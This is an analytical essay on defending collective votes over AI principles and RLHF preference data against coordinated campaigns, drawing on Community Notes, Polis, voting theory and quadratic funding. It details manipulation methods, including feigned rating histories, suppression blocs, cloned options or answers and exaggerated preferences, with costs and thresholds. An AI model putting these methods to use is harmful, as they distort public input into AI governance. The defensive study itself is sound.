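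### Anthropic's constitution since the experiment

CIP hoped that developers would build similar processes into their main models. However, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, credits Anthropic staff, several Claude models, other contributors and external reviewers, but no public vote or representative panel.

The format has also changed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that Anthropic was moving away from a simple list of principles. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review essay, describes the new document as an extended explanation of why Claude should behave in certain ways.

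The calculation about ten copies therefore applies to the 2023 experiment and to any developer that still draws principles from a list, but not directly to the current constitution. To change that document, a campaign would have to persuade its authors. If Anthropic gave them the results of another public vote, the GAC calculations would still show which statements a campaign could promote or block, but the authors would decide what to do with the results.

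## Using bridging-based ranking when raters coordinate

In the Polis examples, a small bloc of voters could block a statement by voting differently enough to form its own group. On X, volunteers write Community Notes, which are short texts that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows the ones that score high enough. The scoring algorithm places raters on a continuous scale instead of in groups, and it favors notes that raters across the scale like.

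A convener can use the same method on votes about principles. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study done with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, applied it to "agree" votes instead of "helpful" ratings. But most of the evidence about manipulation comes from fact-checking on X, which publishes its code and ratings.

### How the score works

A rater marks a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm models each rating as a sum:

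predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Overall mean | How readily raters in general call notes helpful |
| Rater intercept | How generous this rater is |
| Rater factor | The rater's position on the main line of disagreement, which on X is usually left against right |
| Note factor | The note's slant along the same line |
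| Note intercept | The support that the other terms don't explain |

The software infers raters' political leanings from their ratings alone. It uses matrix factorization, which takes a huge, mostly blank table of raters and notes and finds the numbers for each that best reproduce the existing ratings. If a rater with a factor of −0.4 likes a note with a factor of −1, their product is +0.4, so the model attributes much of that support to shared opinions and little to the note's quality.

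X shows a note only if its intercept is above about 0.40. The note's factor must also be between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes heavily slanted notes (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*).

For a single note, the calculation amounts to fitting a straight line to a plot with each rater's factor on the horizontal axis and their rating on the vertical axis. The line's slope is the note's factor. Its height at zero is the note's intercept, which is the expected rating from someone who leans neither way.

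Suppose five raters at −0.4 give a note 1 and five at +0.4 give it 0. The line through these ratings falls from 1 to 0 and passes through 0.5 midway between the two groups.

| Raters | Share rating the note helpful | Intercept |
|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 50% | 0.50 |
| The ten, plus 20 supporters at −0.4 | 83% | 0.50 |
| The ten, plus five supporters at +0.4 | 67% | 0.75 |

The 20 extra supporters change nothing because the line already passes through 1 at −0.4. The five on the other side raise the average there from 0 to 0.5, which lifts the middle of the line.

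Unlike this toy version, the real algorithm subtracts the overall mean and the rater's intercept, and adds penalties that pull the estimates towards zero. With the penalties that Truong and colleagues list, scaled to X's average of about 69 ratings per note, the original note would score about 0.08. The 20 same-side supporters would raise it to about 0.20, and the five from the other side would raise it to about 0.21. A one-sided bloc gains something because the penalties keep the line from becoming steep enough to explain all of its support. But against the same five opponents, no number of supporters at −0.4 could take the note past about 0.27.

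### Accounts that only appear to disagree

This protection depends on how accurately the algorithm infers raters' positions from their past ratings. Meta's *Community Notes* likewise mentions how people rate things as one sign of whether their views differ.

In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) examined what happens if one actor controls several accounts whose rating histories make them look like people who disagree. When all of these accounts support the same note, the algorithm counts this as agreement between opposing sides. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at the AI company xAI, so they know the system well but have an interest in showing that its safeguards work.

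In their simulation, 100 such accounts ended up spread between −0.4 and +0.4. The researchers then took real notes less than two weeks old and calculated how many added ratings each would have needed to pass 0.40. The table gives the share that needed fewer than ten.

| Note's starting score | Using positions the simulated accounts reached | Using the wider range of real raters |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
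| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes short of the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main estimate is that up to 10.7% of notes scoring below the median could pass this way. That estimate assumes more extreme positions than the simulated accounts reached, so 7.0% is a better estimate of the simulated method's effect. The worst notes could not pass in either case. The notes that could were mostly mediocre ones that already had some support.

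Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost at $30.50 per note, made up of $30 for ten phone numbers at $3 each per month and 50 cents for the labour of casting ten ratings. The estimate covers only the core algorithm, without X's other safeguards. It also omits the labour of building the rating histories. Each simulated account first rated 100 notes, which would add $50 for ten accounts at five cents a rating, unless the attacker automated the work.

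A campaign with real supporters does not need to obtain phone numbers, because its supporters already have them. It is harder to find people whose rating records place them on both sides of the divide. An organiser could ask members to build misleading records, and identity checks would not stop this. Those members' earlier ratings would be insincere even if they sincerely supported the final note.

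The same analysis found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. If the note's raters are bunched on one side and all like it, a "not helpful" rating from someone further out on that side can tilt the line in the note's favor. An honest objector could therefore accidentally help a principle to pass. This can't happen when the existing raters balance out around the middle of the scale, which is a good reason not to announce scores until both sides have voted.

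### Safeguards around the core algorithm

X adds several checks to the basic score. Selvam and colleagues discuss how these checks would affect accounts that one actor controls. The last column of the table is an inference about a different case, in which real supporters rate a note because a campaign asked them to.

| Safeguard | How it works | Likely effect on organised real supporters |
|---|---|---|
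| Correlated-rater checks | X drops the ratings of accounts that rate together suspiciously often, or recalculates without them | Weak if they act together only once |
| Active-rater check | X recalculates without the most active 0.1% of raters | Little, if each person rates only a few notes |
| Minimum on each side | A note needs at least four helpful ratings from each side of zero | Stops a one-sided group that has no other support, but not a group with members on both sides |
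| Solicited-rating check | X recalculates using only ratings that it asked contributors for | Strong, if the people who respond are typical |

The first two checks work best against accounts that an attacker reuses for many notes, but someone who wants to promote one principle in one consultation does not need to reuse accounts.

The solicited-rating check, which X added as a result of this research, deals with the problem more directly. Contributors often rate notes they happen to see or that someone sends them to. X also asks for ratings through notifications and a feed called "Needs Your Help". If a note's score on the solicited ratings alone differs too much from its score on all ratings, X does not show it as helpful. A campaign can send its members to a note, but it has much less control over whom X asks to rate it.

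Suppose a platform has 10,000 contributors, and 200 of them belong to a campaign. All 200 rate the campaign's note, as do 100 other people, so campaign members supply two-thirds of the ratings. The platform then asks 500 randomly chosen contributors to rate the note. About ten will be campaign members. If all ten respond and a fifth of the others do, the campaign supplies about 9% of the solicited ratings. This check works just as well if the campaign's members are sincere, because it corrects only for who turned up.

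Selvam and colleagues estimate that sampling 1% of raters would multiply the cost of manipulation by a hundred, from $30.50 to roughly $3,000, because an attacker would need about 100 accounts to get one into the sample. This estimate illustrates the principle but doesn't measure the deployed check, for which the paper gives neither a sampling rate nor a success rate. That check may also be less random than the estimate assumes, particularly if campaign members can open the feed and find their note there.

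Publication provides further protection because more people see and rate a note once X shows it, and a bad note can then lose its status. The 10.7% figure doesn't account for this or for any of the checks in the table.

### Voting good notes down

A one-sided bloc has little power to promote a note but much more power to suppress one. Suppose five raters at −0.4 and five at +0.4 all rate a note 1, giving it an intercept of 1 in the toy version. If ten opponents at +0.4 then rate it 0, the average rating on that side falls to a third and the intercept falls to 0.67. The opponents don't have to look diverse, because a note needs support from their side and they can withhold it.

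Truong and colleagues tested suppression on simulated data, so they knew each note's true helpfulness. They simulated 10,750 raters giving 20,000 notes about 1.84 million ratings, distributed as they are on X, and ran X's open-source algorithm on the data. Some raters were "bad", meaning they rated poor notes honestly but voted against notes that deserved to be published.

When bad raters attacked helpful notes of every slant, the system published only unhelpful notes once these raters made up about 12% of the total. They did not coordinate, but they all had the same targets.

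This is partly explained by a filter that removes raters if fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match the algorithm's verdicts. The filter caught most bad raters when there were few of them. Once they made up around 12% of raters, they had shifted the verdicts so much that their own ratings looked accurate, and the filter stopped removing them. Any system that scores raters by their agreement with the consensus has this weakness, because a large enough bloc changes the consensus.

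Other bad raters attacked only good notes with a particular slant. When they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed all of these notes and left the rest almost untouched. The share needed to suppress 90% of the targets ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on how polarised the raters were and whether they mostly rated notes from their own side. Even when the filter caught many of these attackers, it performed badly because most of the raters it removed were honest.

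These results cover the core algorithm and the helpfulness filter but not the correlated-rater, active-rater or solicited-rating checks, so they may overstate the danger on X. But the simulation assigned raters to notes at random, whereas real campaign members can choose which note to rate, so a campaign against one note might need a much smaller share of all raters.

In March 2025, for example, the operator of Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, asked them to rate a note on one of the channel's X posts as not helpful. The note had reached helpful status about three hours after its author proposed it, and it lost that status about a day later. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reports at least twenty other such requests by this channel and another. The timing suggests the request worked, but the note might have lost its status anyway as more people rated it. The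 subscribers who responded may well have been real contributors who thought the note was wrong.

One proposed defence gives less weight to raters whose ratings are poor indicators of a note's quality. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) estimate each rater's weight from how closely the rater's ratings follow the notes' scores, after removing the effect of ideology. They tested this method on 45 million real ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. They formed 100 groups of 10 to 80 established raters, with each group drawn from one side, and had every group reject highly rated notes from the other side.

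The weighting reduced the average squared shift in the targets' scores by 8% to 39%. At 39%, the typical shift was still 78% as large as without it. The weights also depend on the raters' records, so a person could rate honestly for months and then use the resulting influence against a few targets, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge.

This defence is less suitable for questions of value than for questions of fact. Goyal and colleagues justify unequal weights by treating Community Notes as a way to gather information, not as a vote. If an expert spots an error that others miss, their ratings may count for less at first but regain weight once the facts are known. Someone with an unusual view about how AI should treat animals may never be vindicated by facts, and would lose influence for disagreeing with most people.

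### A sincere minority on both sides of the divide

A campaign's supporters may really come from both sides. Neither manipulation study tests this case, so the following is an inference from how the line fit works.

Suppose people are voting on a principle that AI models should refuse to imitate living illustrators. Ten participants at −0.4 and ten at +0.4 vote against it, so its intercept in the toy version is 0. An illustrators' association then brings in 30 members, 15 from each side, who all vote in favour. Support on each side rises to 15 out of 25, or 60%. The line is therefore flat and the intercept is 0.6, the same as the principle's overall share of the vote. Bridging provides no protection here because the association's members differ on the main divide and agree only on the question they came to vote on.

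The algorithm would score 30 accounts with feigned histories the same as the illustrators, but a convener should treat the two groups differently. Someone who feigned a history voted against their own views on other questions, so removing those votes makes the result more accurate. The illustrators voted honestly throughout, so removing their votes would discard real opinions. The only problem is that they turned out in greater numbers than everyone else. A solicited sample corrects this without anyone having to decide who is sincere.

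*Two Fault Lines* (2026) offers some evidence that a single scale misses important divides. It identifies a second line of disagreement in the Community Notes data, largely independent of left and right, which it provisionally interprets as trust in institutions. A one-dimensional rule can't distinguish a note that appeals to people at one end of this second line from a note that is less popular in general. The documented harm is therefore that the rule underrates some notes that appeal to both left and right, whereas in the illustrators' example it overrates a minority's principle.

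*Two Fault Lines* recommends adding a second dimension as a remedy. Goyal and colleagues are more cautious, because most raters have seen so few notes that an extra dimension may fit noise. They point out that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress, although members of Congress vote along party lines much more than the public does. Selvam and colleagues worry that the algorithm might then reward agreement between people who differ only in their taste for humour or a particular tone.

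The results in Goyal and colleagues' appendix support a second dimension more than their argument does. With the ordinary algorithm, adding one reduced the error in predicting ratings left out of training by about 13%, from 0.082 to 0.071. But after ten ratings, a note's estimated score was further from its later value with two dimensions than with one (an error of 0.96 against 0.82). After 160 ratings, it was slightly closer (0.066 against 0.073). These note-score errors compare each version with its own later estimates, so they measure how quickly the scores settle, not whether they are right. They still suggest that a convener should add a dimension only if each principle will get well over a hundred votes.

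Even two dimensions might not separate the illustrators from everyone else. If the illustrators agree with each other only about illustration, they will look like ordinary participants on any scale built from votes on other subjects.

### Ranking AI principles

A vote on AI principles differs from Community Notes in ways that make some attacks easier and some defences cheaper.

The algorithm treats a new rater as neutral until it has enough ratings to estimate their position. This affects newcomers on X, but it affects every rater in a one-off consultation. In the earlier example, five of the ten raters were in favour at −0.4 and five were against at +0.4. If 20 supporters join and the software still places them at zero, the intercept rises from 0.5 to 0.83. It would have stayed at 0.5 if the software had placed them at −0.4, where they belong. The one-sided campaign is therefore credited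 with broad agreement, even though no one misrepresented their views.

X requires a rater to make at least ten ratings before their votes may count, according to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*. A convener can do better by having everyone vote first on a common set of statements about many subjects. The software can estimate each rater's position from those votes alone, then use these positions to score the contested principles. Keeping the statements secret until voting opens would make it harder for an organiser to tell supporters how to answer.

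A campaign needs fewer people to reach the simulated thresholds of 5% to 20% of raters when the process is small. Among the 1.15 million X raters in the data that Truong and colleagues used, that would be between 58,000 and 231,000 people. In a process with 332 participants, it would be between 17 and 66. The thresholds may not apply exactly to such a small vote, but many campaigns could recruit 66 people.

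A small process can also collect a more complete set of ratings. In the main simulations, raters had supplied less than 1% of the possible ratings, and the algorithm failed to publish 30% to 40% of helpful notes even under favourable conditions with no bad raters. When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3%. The two sets of notes also differed in how much their quality varied, so missing ratings may not explain the whole gap. But if a convener has 300 participants and a shortlist of 40 principles, asking everyone to vote on every principle is a practical way to get better estimates.

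X lets people choose which notes to rate, but a convener can assign principles to participants instead. Suppose 1,000 people each vote on 40 of 200 principles, and 50 of them belong to a campaign. If the convener assigns the principles at random, about ten of the 200 votes on the campaign's favourite principle will come from its members. If members can seek it out, all 50 will vote on it and supply about a fifth of its votes. Random assignment keeps a campaign's share of the votes close to its share of the participants, but it can't correct that share if an open call has already inflated it.

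A principle can't win support across a divide if hardly anyone from one side takes part. *Two Fault Lines* describes this problem in the smallest language communities on X, where notes fail because the raters whose agreement they need are absent. A boycott could have the same effect in a consultation. If each principle needed four supporters from each side, none could pass when one side had only three participants. The convener would have to recruit more people from that side or judge the principles another way.

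Publishing X's data helps researchers, but it also lets an attacker estimate where each account stands while ratings are still coming in. The convener of a one-off vote can avoid most of this risk by releasing the code beforehand and the votes only after voting closes. The disadvantage of a one-off vote is that its result is final, so later raters can't correct a mistake as they can with a note on X. The 0.40 threshold was set for "helpful" ratings on one platform, so a convener needs to choose a different vote's threshold from a trial and announce it before the real vote.

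The solicited-rating check is the easiest safeguard to adapt. Alongside the open vote, the convener can put the same principles to a panel drawn at random from the population, then calculate a separate score for each group, with both groups of voters on the same scale. If a principle scores 0.55 in the open vote and 0.20 on the panel, the convener should not present it as common ground, even if no one finds a campaign behind it. The panel has to be large enough to distinguish a real gap from sampling error. With 30 votes on a principle, the margin of error for its simple share of support is about 18 percentage points, and with 200 it is about 7.

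## Counting and weighting so that copies add no influence

A convener who can't afford a random panel to check an open vote can still count the votes differently. The right method depends on whether a campaign has added options or voters. If it submitted ten wordings of one principle, the convener can merge them. Merging wouldn't remove the extra votes if the campaign instead brought 1,000 people to vote for a single wording.

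### Copied options

In an election, options are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, calls a voting rule independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins, or which other option wins if none of them does.

The Borda count fails this test. Each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Suppose 100 people choose between A, "answer medical questions with care", and B, "refuse medical questions". B's supporters then add B2, a clumsier wording of B that everyone ranks just below B.

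| | Before B2 | After B2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 voters rank | A, B | A, B, B2 |
| 40 voters rank | B, A | B, B2, A |
| Points for A | 60 | 120 |
| Points for B | 40 | 140 |
| Points for B2 | – | 40 |

B now wins, although 60 of the 100 voters still prefer A. Nine such copies would overturn a 90% majority. This result depends on the copies being slightly worse than the original. If voters ranked B and its copies in random order, A would stay ahead no matter how many copies there were.

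When people vote only for their favourite, an organiser can gain by copying the opponents' option instead of their own. If A's 60 supporters split 35 to 25 between two versions of A, B wins with 40 votes.

Tideman proposed a rule that is almost always independent of clones. It compares options in pairs and builds a ranking, starting with the most decisive results. In the example, B beats B2 by 100 to 0 and A beats each of them by 60 to 40, so A wins with or without the copy.

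Real copies are rarely perfect, because a few voters usually see a difference. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) proves that no rule can pass the test for near-copies if it follows the majority when there are only two options. For example, suppose A and A2 are near-copies, and 49 voters rank A, A2, B, another 49 rank B, A, A2, and the last two rank A, B, A2. Without A2, A beats B by 51 to 49. Without A, B beats A2 by 51 to 49. So whichever option wins with all three on the ballot, removing one of the copies can change the result. Merging near-copies before the vote avoids this, but somebody has to decide which differences matter, as the organisers of the Anthropic experiment did by hand.

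### Near-identical answers in preference training

Copies can also distort reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a developer uses their choices to train a model. The developer first fits a score r to each answer, usually with this formula:

probability that x beats y = e^r(x) ÷ (e^r(x) + e^r(y))

An answer that scores one point more than another should win about 73% of their comparisons. When people disagree with each other, it may be impossible to find scores that reproduce every result. The standard method then ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others in the data, much like a Borda count. Adding a near-copy of one answer can therefore change the scores substantially, as Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*.

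Suppose there are three possible replies to a medical question: a hedged answer, a frank answer and a refusal. The hedged answer beats the frank one in 55% of comparisons. The hedged answer beats the refusal in 70% of comparisons, and the frank answer beats it in 75%.

| | Average win rate with one refusal | Average win rate with five near-identical refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged reply | 62.5% | 67.5% |
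| Frank reply | 60% | 70% |

The four extra refusals put the frank reply in first place, though nobody has changed their mind. A campaign for frank replies could therefore gain by submitting copies of an answer it dislikes. This is possible only if participants can add answers, and in OpenAI's collective alignment study, the company supplied them.

Procaccia and colleagues correct for copies by giving each answer a weight. They use embeddings to place answers on a map, with similar answers close together. An answer's weight is the share of the map that lies closer to it than to any other answer. They then weight each comparison by the product of its two answers' weights.

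In their example, the map is a square with answers at three corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. They then add a near-copy of one of the two answers that have a weight of 0.375. The original's weight falls to 0.025 and the copy gets 0.395, so together they have 0.42, about 12% more than the original had alone. If every answer had equal weight, the increase would have been 50%, from a third to a half.

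A developer can set any limit, however small, on how much an added answer may change the scores, and the weighting guarantees that an answer close enough to an existing one will stay within it. This assumes that each person values similar answers similarly and that the win rates in the data match those in the population. The second assumption fails if a campaign's supporters are overrepresented among the raters.

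In a test, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, adding near-copies moved the highest score from romance to art. Under the weighted method, the scores barely changed. Because the test used simulated raters and a single prompt, it can't show how often copies distort real training data.

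### Near-copies in a list of arguments

The guarantee above covers one added copy, but a campaign with an AI model can produce thousands. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, limit the total visibility of a campaign's near-copies in a feed, however many there are. Their simplest method works as follows:

1. Choose a distance and link all posts that are closer together than that.
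2. Treat posts with exactly the same links as one group, give every group an equal share of the feed, and divide each share among the group's members.
3. Repeat this for every distance from zero up to a limit beyond which posts count as unrelated, and average the results.

If a campaign adds 900 rewordings of one post to a feed of 100 unrelated posts, and every post is equally likely to appear, the campaign gets 90% of the feed. If each rewording differs from the original by at most a twentieth of the limit, any two rewordings differ by at most a tenth of the limit. The method then treats the whole campaign as one group, with 1% of the feed, at nine-tenths of the distances. Even if the campaign took the entire feed at the remaining distances, its average share would be just under 11%. The paper's general bound is much looser, and in a feed of this size it is useful only if the copies are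 almost identical.

A campaign can escape the limit by posting messages that really differ from one another. This does little harm if the convener is collecting arguments, because the convener wants new ones. But the method also makes people less visible when they independently make the same point. It is therefore suited to choosing which comments people read, but not to counting how many people agree.

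### Reweighting a skewed sample

None of these methods affects the 1,000 people who all vote for one principle. Survey companies correct an unbalanced sample by weighting each participant by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

Suppose 1,000 illustrators and 1,960 other people vote on a rule against imitating living artists. All the illustrators and 30% of the others support it, so total support is 53.6%. If illustrators make up 0.2% of adults, reweighting the votes by occupation reduces support to 30.1%.

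The correction works because the view is correlated with a trait whose share of the population is known. In the earlier turnout example, supporters of a view held by 2% of adults made up 50.5% of participants. If they had the same mix of ages, regions and occupations as the other participants, reweighting by those traits would leave the result at 50.5%. Weighting by opinion would correct the result only if the convener already knew how common the opinion was.

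A random survey can estimate how common related attitudes, such as trust in AI companies, are in the population, and weighting responses to match may remove part of the error. Participants can still misreport their traits. An illustrator who ticks "other occupation" has about 250 times the weight of one who answers honestly.

### Giving a bloc its share of the list

A convener choosing a list of principles can limit what a bloc gains without knowing anything about its members except their votes. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) points out that Polis's main way of ranking comments amounts to approval voting, in which the options with the most supporters win. If 1,000 people choose a list of ten principles this way and 510 of them approve the same ten, those ten fill the whole list and the other 490 people get no places on it.

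Proportional rules prevent this. With n voters and k places, a group of at least ℓ × n ÷ k voters is entitled to at least ℓ places. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (2022) states this for voters who all approve the same single party. *Proportional Justified Representation* (2016) extends it to groups whose members agree on at least ℓ options but may also like others. In the example, each place requires 100 voters, so the bloc is entitled to five places. The other 490 voters are entitled to four if they agree on four principles, and the last place depends on the details of the rule.

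These entitlements are minimums, so they cap a bloc only when its opponents also agree with each other. If 200 people approve the same ten principles and the other 800 scatter their votes so widely that no principle gets 100 of them, the 200 could take all ten places without breaking the rule. To cap the bloc even then, a convener can give each voter an equal share, here a hundredth of a place, and select a principle only if its supporters have enough unused shares to make up a whole place. Selecting it uses up those shares, so the 200 can fill only two places. The convener could leave the other eight empty or fill them from a second vote.

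A proportional rule also doesn't correct for unequal turnout. The campaign that made up 50.5% of participants would get five of the ten places, although it makes up 2% of the population, a share that would entitle it to none.

Under a proportional rule, a longer list of principles lets smaller groups secure a place on it. In the Anthropic experiment, with 1,002 participants and 75 principles, the rule would have entitled any 14 people who agreed on a statement to a place, even if the other 988 rejected it. Their one principle would have been used in only 1.3% of the training draws. The rule could protect a disabled minority whose needs others overlook, but it could also admit a principle that harms everyone else. The group-aware consensus score has the opposite weakness, since it lets a small group block what most people want.

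Proportional selection is better suited to summarizing public opinion than to choosing a set of rules that one model must follow all at once. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) uses it for summaries, treating each statement as a whole viewpoint and giving people a claim to one statement that represents them well. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) adds a check for near-copies. A list fails the check if replacing one of its opinions with one unlike any of the others would still leave people proportionally represented.

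These rules also need fairly complete votes. In Taiwan's consultation on Uber, participants voted on an average of about 11 of the 197 comments, so a group could be counted as agreeing on a comment that most of its members never saw.

### How much independent evidence a bloc provides

A thousand people who answer a common call provide less evidence about public opinion than a thousand people who decide separately. If the answers of any two participants have a correlation of ρ, then n answers are as informative as this number of independent ones:

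effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| ρ | 1,000 participants | 10,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The effective size can't go far above 1 ÷ ρ, so recruiting more people soon stops helping.

Suppose the same consultation were run many times. In some runs a campaign's email would go out and many participants would vote yes together, while in others nobody would send it. Here, ρ is the share of the variation in individual answers that comes from common causes like that email. The ρ in Meng's formula is a different quantity, which relates taking part to holding a view.

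A real consultation runs only once, which makes ρ hard to estimate. A thousand yes votes look the same whether one email produced them or a thousand people reached the same conclusion alone. The detection methods described earlier can't distinguish these cases, because they also link people who are merely alike. Small errors in ρ matter too. With 1,000 participants, raising ρ from 0.001 to 0.01 reduces the effective number of independent participants from 500 to 91.

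Even the right value of ρ corrects only the margin of error and leaves the estimate unchanged. If ρ is 0.01, the 3,960 participants in the turnout example count as about 98, and the margin grows from 1.6 to about 10 percentage points. The reported figure is still 50.5%, far from the true 2%.

### Discounting people who usually act together

Correlation discounts go further and reduce the support itself. Much of the practical experience comes from quadratic funding, a way of dividing money among public projects. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

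funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Under quadratic funding, a project gets $10,000 if 100 people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. Rewarding broad support also rewards anyone who can organise it. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018), an early paper on the method, calls collusion "perhaps the greatest challenge", because the communities that the method should encourage can also collude easily.

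The funding formula adds a subsidy of 2√(cᵢcⱼ) for each pair of contributors. In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Vitalik Buterin proposed multiplying each pair's subsidy by M ÷ (M + T), where T measures how much the two people give to the same projects and M is a constant. If M is $10, two people who each give $1 to one project attract a subsidy of $1.82 instead of $2. Two people who each give $1,000 attract about $20 instead of $2,000.

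The discount limits how much each pair of colluders can extract, but the number of pairs grows faster than the number of colluders. Ten colluders could extract up to $900, and a hundred up to $99,000. *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2023) found that pairwise discounting does not meet its technical definition of resistance to collusion. The discount may also make little difference in practice. In one grant round on the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin, it changed each project's funding by no more than about $100, according to a later post in the *Pairwise coordination subsidies* discussion.

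*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes a discount based on groups that Gitcoin now often uses. For each pair of groups, the algorithm ignores people who belong to both and pays a subsidy only if members of each group contributed. Between late 2023 and the study, 32 of Gitcoin's 38 funding rounds used this method, alone or blended with ordinary quadratic funding. All eight volunteer managers the researchers interviewed thought it divided money better, though one of the researchers had worked for Gitcoin.

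The same idea could apply to votes on AI principles. Two people who had agreed on most earlier statements would together count for less than two people who had usually disagreed.

### Communities with real shared interests

A discount can't distinguish a campaign from a community whose members agree because they have the same needs. Deaf users might vote alike on every statement about voice assistants without anyone organising them. A participant in the discussion of Buterin's proposal raised this objection about people who always support climate projects. One of the Gitcoin managers said this had happened at Gitcoin, where donors lost influence after independently agreeing on which projects were good.

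Buterin conceded that his formula penalises strong, sincere preferences more than ordinary quadratic funding does, but argued that the discount doesn't carry over from one funding round to the next. He added that climate projects attract people from very different backgrounds, who would lose little, and that close-knit groups need the subsidy less because they have other ways to pay for what they want.

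That last reply is reasonable for grants but weak for AI rules, because a community can raise money for its own software project but can't pay for a change in how a company's model treats its members. Another participant asked whether a vote uses people as "pain sensors or as decision makers". A discount does little harm to a search for good suggestions, but it would distort a count of the people a rule would hurt.

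Colluders can also avoid the discount. Gitcoin tried grouping donors by the exact set of projects they had supported, but dropped this because colluders could appear unconnected by each adding small donations to a different mix of projects. With ten projects, up to 512 people could back the same one and all be in different groups. In a vote on principles, an organiser could tell supporters to back the same principle but vote differently from each other on the rest. Buterin acknowledged a related risk that two colluders could separately persuade strangers to back their projects, and doubted that any funding method could prevent it.

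An organised campaign can give its members such instructions, but a community whose members merely agree has nobody to give them, so the discount may fall hardest on that community, which it was not meant to penalise. Using real group memberships would make evasion harder, but only about 20% of Gitcoin's donors had published usable records of theirs. Collecting such records for a vote on AI would also mean asking people to reveal which groups they belong to.

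### Participants who exaggerate

Supporters can gain influence by overstating their preferences as well as by turning out. A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting what they want. A false-name-proof method instead removes the incentive to vote under extra identities.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof. Under one of them, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group by claiming to care intensely about a feature of the answers that nobody actually cares about.

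Their main theorem is that, with k raters, any strategyproof method (one where no rater can gain by misreporting) can in the worst case deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable total benefit. The proof relies on a classic result in voting theory that such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two outcomes.

Adding assumptions makes a compromise possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median for each feature. If five people rate the importance of caution at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, both the average and the median are 4. If the last person claims 100 instead, the average rises to 22.8 but the median stays at 4. Because the method estimates preferences from noisy comparisons, raters can still gain a little by lying, but quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the limit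 on that gain. The result assumes that a model could combine any level of one feature with any level of another, which is doubtful for features such as caution and helpfulness.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) identifies two other strategyproof methods, assuming that a person's preferences are a weighted sum of an answer's features. One is to hold a separate vote on each choice the model will face and count only which option people prefer, so people gain nothing by claiming a stronger preference. The other is to pick a participant at random and follow that person's preferences. A developer doesn't need to hold the lottery, because a single model can reproduce its average effect.

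The choice between these methods matters when a campaign has raised turnout. If 50.5% of participants sincerely want the same thing, they win every majority vote and determine every median. Under the random draw, they get 50.5% of the influence. Both outcomes give the view far more influence than its 2% share of the population, because no rule against lying can correct for the overrepresentation of people who answer honestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the raters are representative.

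Most of these tools need information that a convener has to plan to collect before voting opens.

| Tool | Problem it solves | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clone-independent voting rule | Exact copies of an option change the winner | Each voter's ranking of the options |
| Weighted reward learning | Near-identical answers distort the scores | Comparisons, and a measure of similarity between answers |
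| Clone-robust feed | Reworded copies crowd out other arguments | A measure of similarity between texts |
| Survey reweighting | People with a known trait are overrepresented | Participants' traits and the population share of each |
| Proportional selection with a cap | A bloc takes every place on a list | Each person's votes on most of the statements |
| Effective sample size | The margin of error is too narrow | An estimate of ρ |
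| Correlation discount | People who usually act together outweigh everyone else | Past votes or group memberships |
| Median or separate votes on each choice | Participants exaggerate their preferences | Each participant's answers, kept separate |

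## Deciding how much a coordinated campaign should count

How much a campaign's support should count depends on what the convener takes the number of supporters to show, so no counting rule can decide it. Two people can agree that a charity wrote 500 letters and that 500 real supporters sent them, but disagree about whether an AI developer should count the letters as 500 responses, one response or none.

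### Three views of organised support

Many people regard organising as ordinary politics. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021) quotes the researcher Shannon McGregor, who calls enlisting supporters for coordinated posting "a routine campaign practice". People don't generally think less of a demonstration because its organisers handed out the placards. In *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?* (2025), Rogers and Righetti compare copied messages to the banners at a protest, where the size of the crowd suggests how seriously to take the cause.

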